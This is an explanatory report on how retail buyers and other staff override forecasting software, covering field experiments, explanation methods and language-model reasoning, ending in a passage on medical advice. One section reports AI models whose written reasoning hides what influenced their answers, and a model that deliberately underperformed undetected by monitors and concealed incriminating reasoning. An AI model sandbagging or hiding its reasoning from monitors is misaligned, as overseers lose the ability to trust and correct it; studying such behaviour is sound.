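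This result gives less support than it first seems to for a very large downward change like the buyer's cut from 5,000 to 1,000, because the researchers' measure of accuracy favours low forecasts. A forecast of 5,000 when customers want 1,000 has an error of 400% of actual demand, while a forecast of 1,000 when customers want 5,000 has an error of only 80%. A planner can therefore improve her average percentage error by forecasting low, even though in the chain's case each mistake would cost $16,000. This makes the 20-point figure a poor guide to profit. The measure's bias can't explain the upward changes that went in the wrong direction, which were mistakes on any measure.

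### What store staff know

Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, examined 19,417 combinations of item and store in five supermarkets. An automated system proposed the orders, and store managers consistently moved some of them from busy days to quieter ones. The system accounted for the cost of stock but not the work of unpacking and shelving it. The managers had to find people to do that work, and they seem to have improved on the system by taking it into account. The researchers then built a rule based on the managers' changes, and it spread the work more evenly than the managers had, with about the same amount of stock.

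A company should welcome this kind of override, in which the managers corrected the system's objective rather than its demand forecast. What they knew also followed regular enough patterns for a program to learn, so the company could get the benefit without asking anyone to change orders by hand every day.

George Mason University describes an experiment that Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha (2020) ran at an American car-parts retailer. An algorithm flagged poorly performing parts for removal from the shelves, and the company's buyers rejected more than half of its choices. In a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. Stores that followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable than those that ignored them.

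For parts that were new to the market, though, the buyers' overrides raised profitability by more than 23%. New parts have no sales history for an algorithm to learn from, but buyers talk to suppliers, who also sell to dealerships and so see early signs of demand. Most of the parts were older, so the overall result went against the buyers. The buyers were deciding whether to stock a part at all, so the percentages don't apply to the size of an order. The results still suggest that the buyer of the 5,000 units should ask how long the product has been on sale before she overrides the software.

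A later experiment had a different result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let merchants at a spare-parts chain change the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm. Profitability was 4.92% higher than with full automation, possibly because the merchants changed an input and left the rest of the calculation to the algorithm. A buyer who knows that a garage chain has just switched brands can raise the forecast, and the software still calculates how that affects stock and cost. Someone who vetoes a final decision has to take over that whole calculation. The two experiments differ in other ways, so this explanation is a guess.

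Convenience-store managers also seem to have used their discretion reasonably well. In *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, Li, Wang and Xu (2025) introduced a simple recommendation system in some of a chain's stores. Service levels rose 2.9% without additional inventory, and managers spent 36.5% less time on ordering. Managers often ordered popular items early or in larger amounts, and told interviewers they expected rises in demand that the system hadn't yet detected. The system used only a moving average, which reacts late to sudden changes, so managers had plenty of room to improve on its recommendations.

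### Information, noise and a lean

A little algebra helps to explain why the same kind of person can improve one forecast and spoil another. Suppose a system's forecasts are right on average. Its error on a given product has a part x that the buyer knows something about and a part u that nobody could foresee. She adjusts the forecast by

x + n + b

where n is noise, meaning random misjudgement, and b is a constant lean, such as always adding a bit to be safe. If she leaves the forecast alone, its average squared error is Var(x) + Var(u), where Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If she adjusts it, the error is Var(u) + Var(n) + b². This assumes that x, n and u are unrelated. The part nobody could foresee is the same in both cases, so her adjustment helps only if

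Var(x) > Var(n) + b²

Suppose a product sells 1,000 units a month. Her information typically shifts the forecast by 100 units, her misjudgements are about 60 units, and she adds 50 units for safety. The left side is 100² = 10,000 and the right side is 60² + 50² = 6,100, so she improves the forecast. If she adds 90 units for safety instead, the right side is 11,700 and she makes the forecast worse, even though her information is just as good.

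Review meetings can easily add noise to forecasts. Fildes and Goodwin describe planners who found an explanation for every swing in a sales graph, including the random ones. They also report a consultant's observation that people change more forecasts early in a meeting and accept the later ones unchanged once they are tired. The planners probably don't know most about the products that happen to be at the top of the list.

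Planners often raise forecasts because they fear empty shelves. At the national retailer that Fildes and Goodwin studied, upward changes increased the average percentage error from 32% to 65%. If the software forecast 500 units, planners might enter 550 because they wanted enough stock to cover all but the most extreme demand. That can be a sensible stock level, but it isn't a forecast of expected demand. If the order rule then adds its own safety stock, the company pays for the same protection twice.

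Pay and blame can bias a buyer's orders in either direction. A buyer who gets angry calls about empty shelves but never sees the cost of unsold stock will order too much, and one whose bonus depends on low stock will order too little. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined a parallel case in lending, where loan officers made the final decision after seeing an AI model's recommendation. The officers added more to profits when they collected and used soft information, which doesn't fit easily into a database, and less when their own interests diverged from the lender's.

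### Blocking the managers at Zalando

A company would like to know which overrides carry information and which are mostly noise before it acts on them. Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, has tried to find out. Its algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, and managers who specialise in a category can then lower the price further. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) tested what happened when Zalando blocked those changes in randomly chosen groups of products. The experiments concern prices, which are easier to correct than orders because a retailer can change a bad price the next week, when a chain that ordered 5,000 units has already bought them. But much as with stock orders, software decides by default and an expert can overrule it.

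The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. To limit the risk, Zalando included only the half of the managers' price changes that compared worst with the algorithm's prices on the profit margin its tools predicted. Where it blocked those changes, revenue fell by 60% but profit rose by 237%. Evidently the managers' discounts had sold a lot of clothes for very little profit.

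The 237% gain is hard to interpret because a percentage gain can be huge when the starting profit is tiny. In one of the groups that Huelden and colleagues compared, the estimated profit without the block was below zero. Fifteen days may also be too short to show the cost of clothes that Zalando failed to sell at the higher prices and had to clear at the end of the season.

Zalando's second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. For 13 days, the company blocked every human change in the treated group, regardless of the change's predicted quality. Revenue fell by 38% on the products that managers had wanted to discount. Profit on those products fell by an estimated 13%, but the estimate was uncertain enough that the true effect could have been zero. There was no significant effect on revenue or profit across the whole assortment, which is unsurprising because managers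 had intervened on only about 7% of the product-country pairs.

The average combined two different results. Blocking the changes that Zalando's tools had ranked in the better half reduced profit on those products by 32%. Blocking the worse half raised profit on its products by about 10%, but this estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. The managers knew about trends that the algorithm had no data on. But they set one discount for all countries, while the algorithm could set a different one for each, which probably explains part of the damage they did.

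Huelden and colleagues recommend using the predicted margin to block weak overrides and let good ones through. That seems sensible for everyday discounts, but it could backfire with a surprising order, because the company would be judging an override with the same software predictions that the override disputes. If the chain's figure of 5,000 comes from a unit-conversion error, a filter that takes 5,000 as the true demand will predict that cutting the order to 1,000 costs the chain $16,000, and will block the correction.

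### Two overrides per machine

A company can instead let its staff choose which decisions to override, but limit how many. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, tested this with 553 workers at a Chinese retailer that runs more than 59,000 smart vending machines. An AI system decided how much of each product to put in a machine. The researchers randomly assigned the workers to three groups. One group could not override the system, one could override it freely, and the third could reduce the system's quantity for at most two products per machine each time.

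| Group | Inventory, compared with no overrides | Sales, compared with no overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Free overrides | 1.95% lower | 1.19% lower |
| At most two reductions per machine | 1.28% lower | No harm |

Unrestricted overrides look like a poor trade. At the chain's prices, and assuming 1,000 units sold a month and 1,000 in stock, they would lose about 12 sales and $48 of profit a month. They would also reduce stock by about 20 units, freeing $117 in cash. That would be worthwhile only if holding those units for a month cost the chain at least $48, or 41% of their value, which could be true of sandwiches but is unlikely for canned drinks. Workers whose overrides were limited achieved about two thirds of the stock reduction without losing sales.

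The limit worked because workers chose better products to override. For example, a worker might want to change the orders for ten products in a machine. She has real information about two of them, worth $5 each, but her guesses about the other eight lose $1 each. With unlimited overrides, she gains $2. With a limit of two, she gains $10 if she picks the two she has information about, but only 40 cents on average if she picks at random. The result suggests that workers have some idea which of their reasons are good, even though they also act on the bad ones when overrides are unlimited.

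Gains were largest for experienced workers and for products in their growth stage, which fits Kesavan and Kushwaha's result for new car parts. The gains were also larger for products on which workers had stronger incentives.

Keeping planners' involvement to a minimum also saves time. *Light-touch forecasting (2025)* describes a way to do this and reports that it was about as accurate as traditional methods, and that planning took 38% less time in an online experiment.

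It is less clear how well a limit would work for surprising orders. The vending workers were making small, routine reductions, and the limit covered only reductions. A buyer allowed two overrides would presumably use one on the order for 5,000, which is the sort of selection the researchers hoped for. But data faults tend to affect many products at once. If a broken sales feed multiplies the forecasts for a whole range by five, the buyer can correct two products and has to let the rest go through. A chain with a limit would therefore need a separate way for staff to report faults, and those reports shouldn't count towards the limit.

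### Stronger reactions to AI's mistakes

People's opinion of a system also affects how much they change its forecasts. Huelden and colleagues suspect that Zalando's managers show algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even though it is more accurate than one's own judgement. The managers said in interviews that they distrusted the algorithm because it lacked transparency. Huelden and colleagues cite Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes.

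In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) asked whether the name "AI" makes this worse. They ran two laboratory experiments in which some people learned that their forecasts came from AI and others that they came from a traditional model. They also studied about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer as it moved from a traditional model to an AI system.

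In the laboratory, calling the forecasts AI made no significant difference by itself to how much people adjusted them. But when the forecasts were poor, people made larger corrections if they believed that AI had produced them. McKinley and colleagues found the same pattern at the retailer, where users also adjusted the AI forecasts more in general. The laboratory result is easier to interpret, because a company that changes its software changes other things at the same time, and planners may adjust a new system's forecasts more simply because the system is new. In both settings, people made smaller adjustments as a system's forecasts improved.

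McKinley and colleagues attribute the stronger reaction to people's higher expectations of AI, which make a bad forecast more of a shock. This reaction can be rational. For example, two planners might each be 90% confident that their system works and think that a broken system misses badly in half of all months. One expects a working system to miss badly in 20% of months, the other in only 5%. After one bad miss, the first planner should be 78% confident that the system works and the second only 47%. The second planner's mistake, if there is one, is expecting so much to begin with. A company that tells staff that its new system is nearly infallible may make them more likely to abandon it at the first error.

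The study also measured how much people adjusted forecasts, which is different from whether their adjustments helped. A bad forecast may need a larger correction. The risk is that planners apply the same correction to next month's forecast, which may not need it. John Aloysius, one of the researchers, advises planners to adjust a forecast only when they know about a special event that the system doesn't cover, such as a strike at a supplier or a competitor running short of stock.

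People can be reluctant to follow a system for reasons other than distrust. In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi gave workers at a Japanese drinks vending machine business an algorithm's advice on which products to stock. On average, they were reluctant to follow it, even though the company rewarded them for higher sales. According to HKUST (2022), the workers said the main reason was the additional work. They became more willing once the algorithm took their own forecasts into account. A manager who saw only how often workers rejected the advice might have concluded that they distrusted the algorithm and spent money on explaining it, when their main objection was the extra work.

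### Catching a faulty number

Most of these studies concern everyday disagreements with software that works, but the buyer worried about the 5,000 wants to know whether she would notice if the software had broken. There is little evidence on this from retail, but a government office unintentionally produced some.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop (2020)* is about call workers who decide which reports about children's welfare to investigate. A tool gave them a risk score for each case, but for a time some of the scores were wrong. Researchers later worked out the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. If the displayed score was high enough, dropping the case required special approval, but workers still investigated only 66% of these cases. They were more likely to reject such a score when it was wrong. They also investigated more of the cases that the tool had scored too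 low than they would have by following it.

They did less well with scores that were too high. They were clearly less likely to investigate a case with an inflated score only in the highest risk group. An order for five times the usual amount, if it is an error, is also an inflated number at the top of the range, so this finding gives the buyer a little encouragement.

Results elsewhere in government are worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms (2021)* reviews a range of studies and concludes that both the public and officials tend to override algorithms in harmful ways. The call workers may have done better because they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records themselves, which gave them facts that contradicted a wrong score. A buyer who has only the sales history lacks that kind of separate information.

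## Do explanations help people tell good forecasts from bad ones?

An explanation might give the buyer some of the information she can't get from the sales history. It may lead her to accept more of the system's advice, make her feel that she understands the advice better, or help her accept the right advice and reject the wrong. An explanation works as a cross-check only if it helps her tell right advice from wrong, and it can easily have the other two effects without doing that.

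Suppose she follows 30% of the system's surge alarms, more or less at random. Each alarm she follows loses the chain $6,000 on average, so the chain loses an average of $1,800 per alarm received. If explanations persuade her to follow 60%, still at random, the loss doubles to $3,600, although she may feel better informed. With seasonal goods, where 60% of alarms are true, each alarm she follows gains $3,200 on average, so the same persuasion would increase the chain's profit. She is no better at telling true alarms from false ones in either case.

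This makes experiments on explanations easy to misread. People may earn more after seeing explanations simply because the software was good and they followed it more often. A fair test has to include cases where the software is wrong. Khanna, Wang and colleagues ran such a test with medical students in *AI Transparency Paradox*. Explanations improved the students' diagnoses when the AI was right and worsened them by about the same amount when it was wrong.

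### Dividing up the 5,000

A feature attribution starts from a baseline, which is usually what the model forecasts when its inputs have typical values. It then gives each input a contribution, and the contributions have to add up to the forecast:

forecast = baseline + contribution of input 1 + contribution of input 2 + …

For the order in the example, the baseline might be 1,000 units, with recent sales in the northern stores adding 2,900 and a planned promotion adding 1,100.

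SHAP, a widely used method, takes its arithmetic from game theory. It treats the inputs as players who have earned a sum of money together and need to divide it. Suppose the chain's model makes these four forecasts:

| What the model receives | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Typical northern sales, no promotion | 1,000 |
| Actual northern sales, no promotion | 3,000 |
| Typical northern sales, planned promotion | 1,200 |
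| Actual northern sales, planned promotion | 5,000 |

If northern sales go in first, they add 2,000 units and the promotion then adds another 2,000. If the promotion goes in first, it adds 200 and northern sales then add 3,800. SHAP averages each input's contribution over the two orderings, which gives 2,900 for northern sales and 1,100 for the promotion. A model with 20 inputs has more than two quintillion possible orderings, so the software uses shortcuts.

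These numbers are easy to misinterpret even when the arithmetic is right. If the supplier cancelled the promotion, the forecast would fall by 2,000, to the 3,000 in the table, although the buyer might expect it to fall by only 1,100. The 1,100 is an average that includes what the promotion would add if northern sales were normal, which they aren't. The contributions also depend on the baseline. If the software compared next month with a December for which the model had forecast 4,500, the contributions would add up to only 500 units.

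The arithmetic is the same whether or not the northern stores really sold those units. If their sales feed has started counting single pieces instead of packs, the model makes the same four forecasts and SHAP produces the same 2,900. The attribution then accurately describes a model that received bad data. The buyer can still use it to narrow her search, by phoning one northern store to ask how many packs it sold last week instead of checking every feed.

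The attribution doesn't show whether the pattern is causal either. Northern customers may have come to like the product, or the northern stores may have run the promotion early. According to *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (2026), promotions affect retail sales more than anything else in a retailer's plan, and researchers have measured dips in sales before and after them, as shoppers stock up and then buy less. If an early promotion caused the high northern sales, the buyer should probably expect lower sales there next month.

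Finally, the pattern may have been real and then ended. The model might have learned how customers responded to promotions when the chain had no competitor in the north. If a discount shop opened there in the spring and the model has no data on competitors, the attribution will look the same as before.

### Models that people can read

SHAP explains a model that has already been built, as does LIME, another common method, which fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour in similar cases. Feddersen and Cleophas (2024), in *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts*, consider such explanations oversimplified. They propose a model that forecasts by starting with a level of demand and adding separate effects for things a retailer knows in advance, such as weekdays, promotions and holidays. The user decides which effects may depend on which others. For example,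 the promotion effect might depend on the weekday, and the holiday effect on both the weekday and the promotion. On real retail data, the model was about as accurate as advanced black-box models and clearly more accurate than statistical methods.

If this model shows 1,100 units for a promotion, it actually added 1,100 units to get its forecast. But people can follow only that last step, because neural networks that nobody can follow calculate the level and the size of each effect. Feddersen and Cleophas also caution that the model doesn't prove that the effects are causal. Past sales have no separate effect and mainly influence the level, so a broken sales feed would probably change the level. The buyer might see a level of 4,700 and a promotion effect of 300, and still not know why the level had jumped.

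Feddersen and Cleophas hope that people will adjust a forecast more precisely if they can see its parts. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) tested this with online workers who adjusted forecasts of real Walmart sales. One group saw only the forecast. A second group also saw the trend, the weekly and yearly cycles and the events that made it up, and a third could adjust each of these parts separately.

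People who saw the parts made fewer harmful adjustments, and their adjustments varied less. But those who could change the parts did worst. One possible reason is that four parts give a person four chances to make a mistake. If she typically misjudges each part by 60 units and the mistakes are unrelated, she will typically misjudge the total by 120. Feddersen interprets the responses as a sign that the extra detail may overwhelm people who haven't had training.

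Users were most satisfied with the design that showed only the forecast, although showing its parts reduced the harm users did. A company that chose its software by asking staff which version they liked would have picked the forecast-only design.

The online workers presumably knew little about Walmart's plans, so most of them could do no better than leave the forecast alone. A buyer who knows that the supplier has cancelled a promotion can improve the forecast by removing the promotion's effect and keeping the rest. Feddersen and Cleophas describe a case study by Vössing and colleagues in which managers made better adjustments when the screen listed the factors used in the forecast. With such a list, managers can tell when they know something that the forecast left out.

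### Staff who overruled the model they understood

The best-known evidence against readable models comes from a field experiment at a fashion company, with employees who decide how many of each product to send to each store (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022, *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*). The company was Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, according to Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*.

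For half of the decisions, employees received recommendations from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, which anyone can follow. The rest came from a machine-learning model they couldn't interpret, which used 16 weeks of data as well as promotions and holidays. The two models were about equally good. When employees felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted more recommendations from the machine-learning model and performed better with it. Overruling the weighted average led to more empty shelves, fewer sales and less revenue.

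DeStefano and colleagues then conducted 31 interviews and identified a habit they call overconfident troubleshooting. Employees overestimated how well they understood the causes of demand, so they rejected the readable model's recommendations. Suppose a store sold 10, 12 and then 20 handbags in the last three weeks, and the formula gives those weeks weights of 20%, 30% and 50%. It recommends about 16 bags. An employee can see that last week's 20 pulled the average up, remembers that a coachload of tourists came in, and sends 12. She may be right, but people can find a story like this for almost any busy week, and the formula lets her see which week's sales raised the recommendation. The machine-learning model doesn't show her how it used each week's sales, so she can't trace its recommendation to a particular week in this way.

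The other part of the explanation is what DeStefano and colleagues call social proofing. Employees knew that respected coworkers had helped develop and test the machine-learning model. Brown quotes the researchers as saying that this involvement and the model's opacity together made people accept its advice, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of opacity alone. The models also used different data. An employee who overruled the readable model because it didn't account for next week's promotion had a fair objection, even if such objections did more harm than good overall.

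Accepting more recommendations helped Tapestry because the recommendations were good. The published accounts don't suggest that employees got better at spotting bad ones. If the machine-learning model had received faulty data, employees would presumably have trusted its recommendations and sent the wrong number of handbags to the stores. Testing by colleagues is useful evidence if they tried the system on past surges and kept the results, because those results provide a track record. But simply knowing that colleagues were involved makes a faulty forecast as persuasive as a sound one.

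Explanations don't always increase trust. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They then saw an AI system's predictions and could revise their own. Some were told which factors influenced the model's predictions in general, some were told which factors influenced its prediction for the couple in question, and some received no explanation. Some people in each group also learned the actual outcome after each couple.

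Ahn and colleagues measured trust by the weight that people gave to the advice:

weight of advice = (final prediction − first prediction) / (AI's prediction − first prediction)

If the buyer expects to sell 1,000 units, sees a forecast of 5,000 and settles on 2,000, she has given the forecast a weight of 25%. Neither kind of explanation reliably increased this weight. Learning the outcomes increased it more, but people's predictions improved only a little. This feedback led some people to go past the AI's number and others to move away from it, often after a case in which they had trusted the AI and it had done worse than their own first guess.

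The buyer shouldn't compromise on a weight of 25% just because the advice is opaque. If she ordered an extra 1,000 units on every alarm, the chain would lose an average of $1,500 each time, assuming that demand is either 1,000 or 5,000. That is better than losing $6,000, but she would lose nothing by ignoring the alarms. She needs a way to tell which alarms are right.

### Checking the answer, not the method

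Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In the earlier example of a maze that may have no way through, a person can trace a path highlighted by the AI system in a few seconds. She accepts the answer if the path works and solves the maze herself if it hits a wall. She can therefore do better with the AI than either would alone, even if the AI is less accurate than she is. Fok and Weld compare this with a class of problems in computer science whose solutions seem hard to find but are quick to check.

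A table of 29 results from earlier studies supports the argument. In five, people could use the explanation to verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, people could not use the explanation this way, and it typically listed or highlighted the inputs that had most influenced the model. The person and the AI together did better than either alone in only three of these 24, and in those three they also did so when the person saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, without an explanation.

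The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld devised the theory to explain studies like these, and they decided which explanations counted as verifiable. Their test would also count an explanation as a failure if it made people much better but still no better than the AI. None of the five successes involves forecasting; four involve answering questions and the fifth is the maze.

Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree. A buyer can't verify next month's sales as she can a path through a maze, but some reasons for the forecast of 5,000 let her check much more of it than others. The best reason might be that a school district has placed a firm order for 4,000 units, because she can call the district to confirm the order and add the usual 1,000 to get 5,000. If the reason is that a rival is closing, she can confirm the closure but has to estimate how many customers will come to her.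 If it is that northern sales are rising, she can confirm the rise but has to judge whether it will last. If it is "complex seasonal interactions", she has nothing to check.

A failed check is less informative than a successful one. If the highlighted path hits a wall, the maze may still have another way through. If the school district has never heard of the order, demand could still jump for another reason.

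### When the software gives its reasons in words

A feature attribution can only identify the model's inputs. A language model can give the buyer a reason she can check, such as that a school district has placed an order, but it can also make up such a reason.

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied how people use such reasons. They built InventoryBench, a set of 1,320 stock-ordering problems. They also had 69 people play an ordering game in a classroom, using three problems based on real sales at the clothing retailer H&M. In every version of the game, a standard formula suggested an order quantity. In some versions, a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then reconsidered that suggestion and wrote out its reasoning.

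The score is profit as a share of what a retailer would earn if it met all demand and never had stock left over:

| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person who sees the formula's suggestion | 0.466 |
| Language model that sees the formula's suggestion | 0.482 |
| The same language model, with a person giving guidance every four rounds | 0.464 |
| Person who sees both suggestions and the language model's reasoning | 0.534 |

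People who read the system's reasoning and made the final decision scored 0.534, compared with 0.482 for the system alone. This is encouraging, since people often make good software worse. But the experiment doesn't show that the reasoning caused the improvement, because no group saw the language model's suggestion without it. People improved even more on the bare formula, which gave no written reasons (0.090 compared with 0.052). Both improvements may have come from people adding their own judgement.

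In one of the three games, some orders never arrived. The formula kept counting them as on their way and so ordered too little. The language model sometimes noticed, but when it didn't, people tended to order more than it suggested. They could see that the goods hadn't come, so they were checking the advice against the facts rather than judging it by how well it was written. People also tended to depart from the advice after sudden jumps in demand. When the product was a blazer, they ordered less than advised in summer and more towards autumn.

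On one product, people with the AI clearly did better on average than whichever of the two did better alone, but on the other two products, Baek and colleagues could not distinguish the average benefit from zero. The game was also easier than the buyer's job in one important way, because players learned the true demand even when they had run out of stock, whereas she would see only that her 1,000 units had sold.

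A convincing reason to expect high demand doesn't guarantee a sensible order. Baek and colleagues varied the costs in the benchmark so that the ideal chance of covering demand ranged from 50% to 95%. As the ideal rose, the language model working alone should have had surplus stock much more often, but its surplus rate only rose from 74% of periods to 76%, while the formula's rose from 47% to 60%. When deliveries were predictable, the best arrangement had the language model estimate demand and the formula turn the estimate into an order. A buyer could do the same by reading the software's reasons for expecting demand of 5,000 and then calculating the order from the chain's own prices.

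### How well AI systems forecast in 2026

The buyer would need reasons less if AI forecasts were nearly always right. Forecasting systems based on language models, which read the news and answer questions about almost any subject, improved quickly in 2026. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said people were still ahead and projected that AI would overtake its user community by April and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. By July, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on the ForecastBench test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In September, an AI system became the first to win the seasonal Metaculus Cup, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence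 now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

The significance of the ForecastBench result is disputed. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time. This is the main objection in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it provides superforecasters' predictions to clients. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) points out that, on some questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August, 442 did worse than the price they had received, and none clearly beat it. A system could therefore score well by copying the market price, but it could not do this to forecast one chain's sales of one product, because no prediction market exists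 for them.

ForecastBench also uses only yes-or-no questions, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out, while the buyer needs a quantity. She could get one by asking for the probability that demand will exceed 2,000 units, then 3,000, then 4,000. At the chain's prices, an extra unit is worth ordering if it has a better than even chance of selling, so if the answers were 70%, 55% and 45%, she should stock between 3,000 and 4,000 units. But a system's success on questions about elections or share prices doesn't show that it would answer these well.

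Many of her questions would also be conditional, such as how much the chain will sell if it runs the promotion. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Researchers there expected the systems to improve gradually but thought they were still behind the best superforecasters.

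Hindustan Times says these systems can explain the reasoning behind their forecasts, which can help persuade decision-makers, though an explanation can make a bad forecast persuasive too.

### Are the written reasons the real ones?

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes two ways a language model's written reasoning can be unfaithful. The reasoning can include statements that don't reflect how the model reached its answer, or it can leave out something that influenced the answer. Omissions are harder for a reader to notice, because everything in the text may be true.

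Researchers test for omissions by adding hints to questions. Each hint points towards a particular answer, and if the model changes its answer to match, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 models that write out their thinking before they answer. In 55.4% of the cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its thinking but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it did so in neither. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence about two thirds of the time.

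The same thing could easily happen in purchasing. Suppose an email in the system's files mentions that head office is hoping for a record month. The language model raises its forecast to 5,000 and writes a justification that cites warm weather and school holidays but not the email. If the vendor makes the model's thinking available, the buyer should ask to see it as well as the justification. On these figures, a buyer who read both would miss the email's influence in about one case in eight.

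A model's explanation can also leave out the model's doubts. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined answers that models had reached through plainly illogical steps they did not disclose. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reviewed its own reasoning in a separate session, it flagged a faulty step in all 13 of its flawed answers, but also in 40 of the other 56. The researchers take results like the 13 out of 13 to suggest that the strongest models are aware of their errors, but the model may just have been too critical. A buyer who used a second session to review a forecast's reasoning should therefore expect many false alarms. A review that flagged nothing would be somewhat reassuring, although 13 flawed answers are too few to rely on.

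Written reasoning may also become less informative as models advance. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests it deliberately underperformed, undetected by the monitors. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was hiding coded messages in ordinary text.

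Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes a related worry about looped transformers, the design Astra reportedly uses. A looped transformer runs text through the same layers of calculation several times, so it can do more of its work before it writes anything down. The safety experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

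Ordering stock is very different from tests in which a model tries to evade its monitors, and there is no obvious reason for a demand forecasting model to hide anything. The more ordinary risk for the buyer is that the written reasons have little to do with the number. This matters less if she checks the reasons and finds them true, because a fact such as a rival's closure is useful to her even if it didn't affect the forecast.

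If the rival is staying open, the faithfulness of the explanation matters much more. If the forecast depended on the closure, she no longer has a reason to believe it and can go back to expecting about 1,000 units. But if the software added the closure afterwards as a plausible story, the forecast of 5,000 may be based on something real that the explanation doesn't mention, such as a rise in northern sales. In that case, the false reason should lower her trust in the software's explanations more than her trust in this forecast.

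If the system is a language model, she can often find out which of these is more likely by telling it that the rival is staying open and asking for the forecast again, several times, since its answers may vary between runs. If the forecast falls to around 1,000, it probably depended on the closure, and she should reject the reason and cancel the order. If it stays near 5,000, it depends on something else, and she still has to find out what.

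## How does the problem change when the advice concerns a patient?

A doctor can get the same kind of surprise as the buyer. Suppose she expects to admit a 70-year-old man with pneumonia, but the hospital's software rates him as safe to treat at home and gives no reason. A mistake by the buyer loses the chain at most $16,000, which it can earn back on other products, but if the doctor makes a mistake, the man may die, and another patient's recovery doesn't make up for that.

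The patient normally has to consent to what the doctor proposes, so the action threshold depends on the patient's values. Suppose 3% of the spots an AI system marks on mammograms turn out to be cancer, and the harm of an unnecessary biopsy counts as 1. A woman who thinks finding a cancer early would do her 50 times as much good has a threshold of 1/(1 + 50), or about 2%, so she should have the biopsy. A woman who puts the benefit at 20 has a threshold of about 4.8% and can reasonably decline. The software may be able to estimate the 3%, but only the patient can say how much she would value finding a cancer early.

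With thresholds this low, doctors should often act on alarms that are mostly false. The buyer's 31% alarm was too weak to justify her order, but it would be more than enough to justify a biopsy. Medical forecasts are also harder to judge because the evidence about them is worse. The buyer sees her sales after a month, while a cancer that a radiologist missed may take years to show.

Treatment also changes the outcome used to score the forecast. Suppose a system warns that 100 patients are likely to deteriorate, and 40 of them would do so if nobody acted. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of those 40 cases, so only 10 patients deteriorate. In the hospital's records, 10% of the warnings came true, compared with the 40% that would have come true without treatment. More effective treatment would make the system look even less accurate. If its developer retrains it on these records, it may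 learn to rate such patients as low risk.

Ordering more units barely affects customer demand, so the chain can reject a forecast and still learn from the date a product sold out. But a hospital that wants to know what would have happened without treatment has to withhold treatment from someone.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes why the project abandoned its most accurate models, which were neural networks.

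The researchers compared models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one set of records, the neural networks scored 0.86, while logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, scored 0.77.

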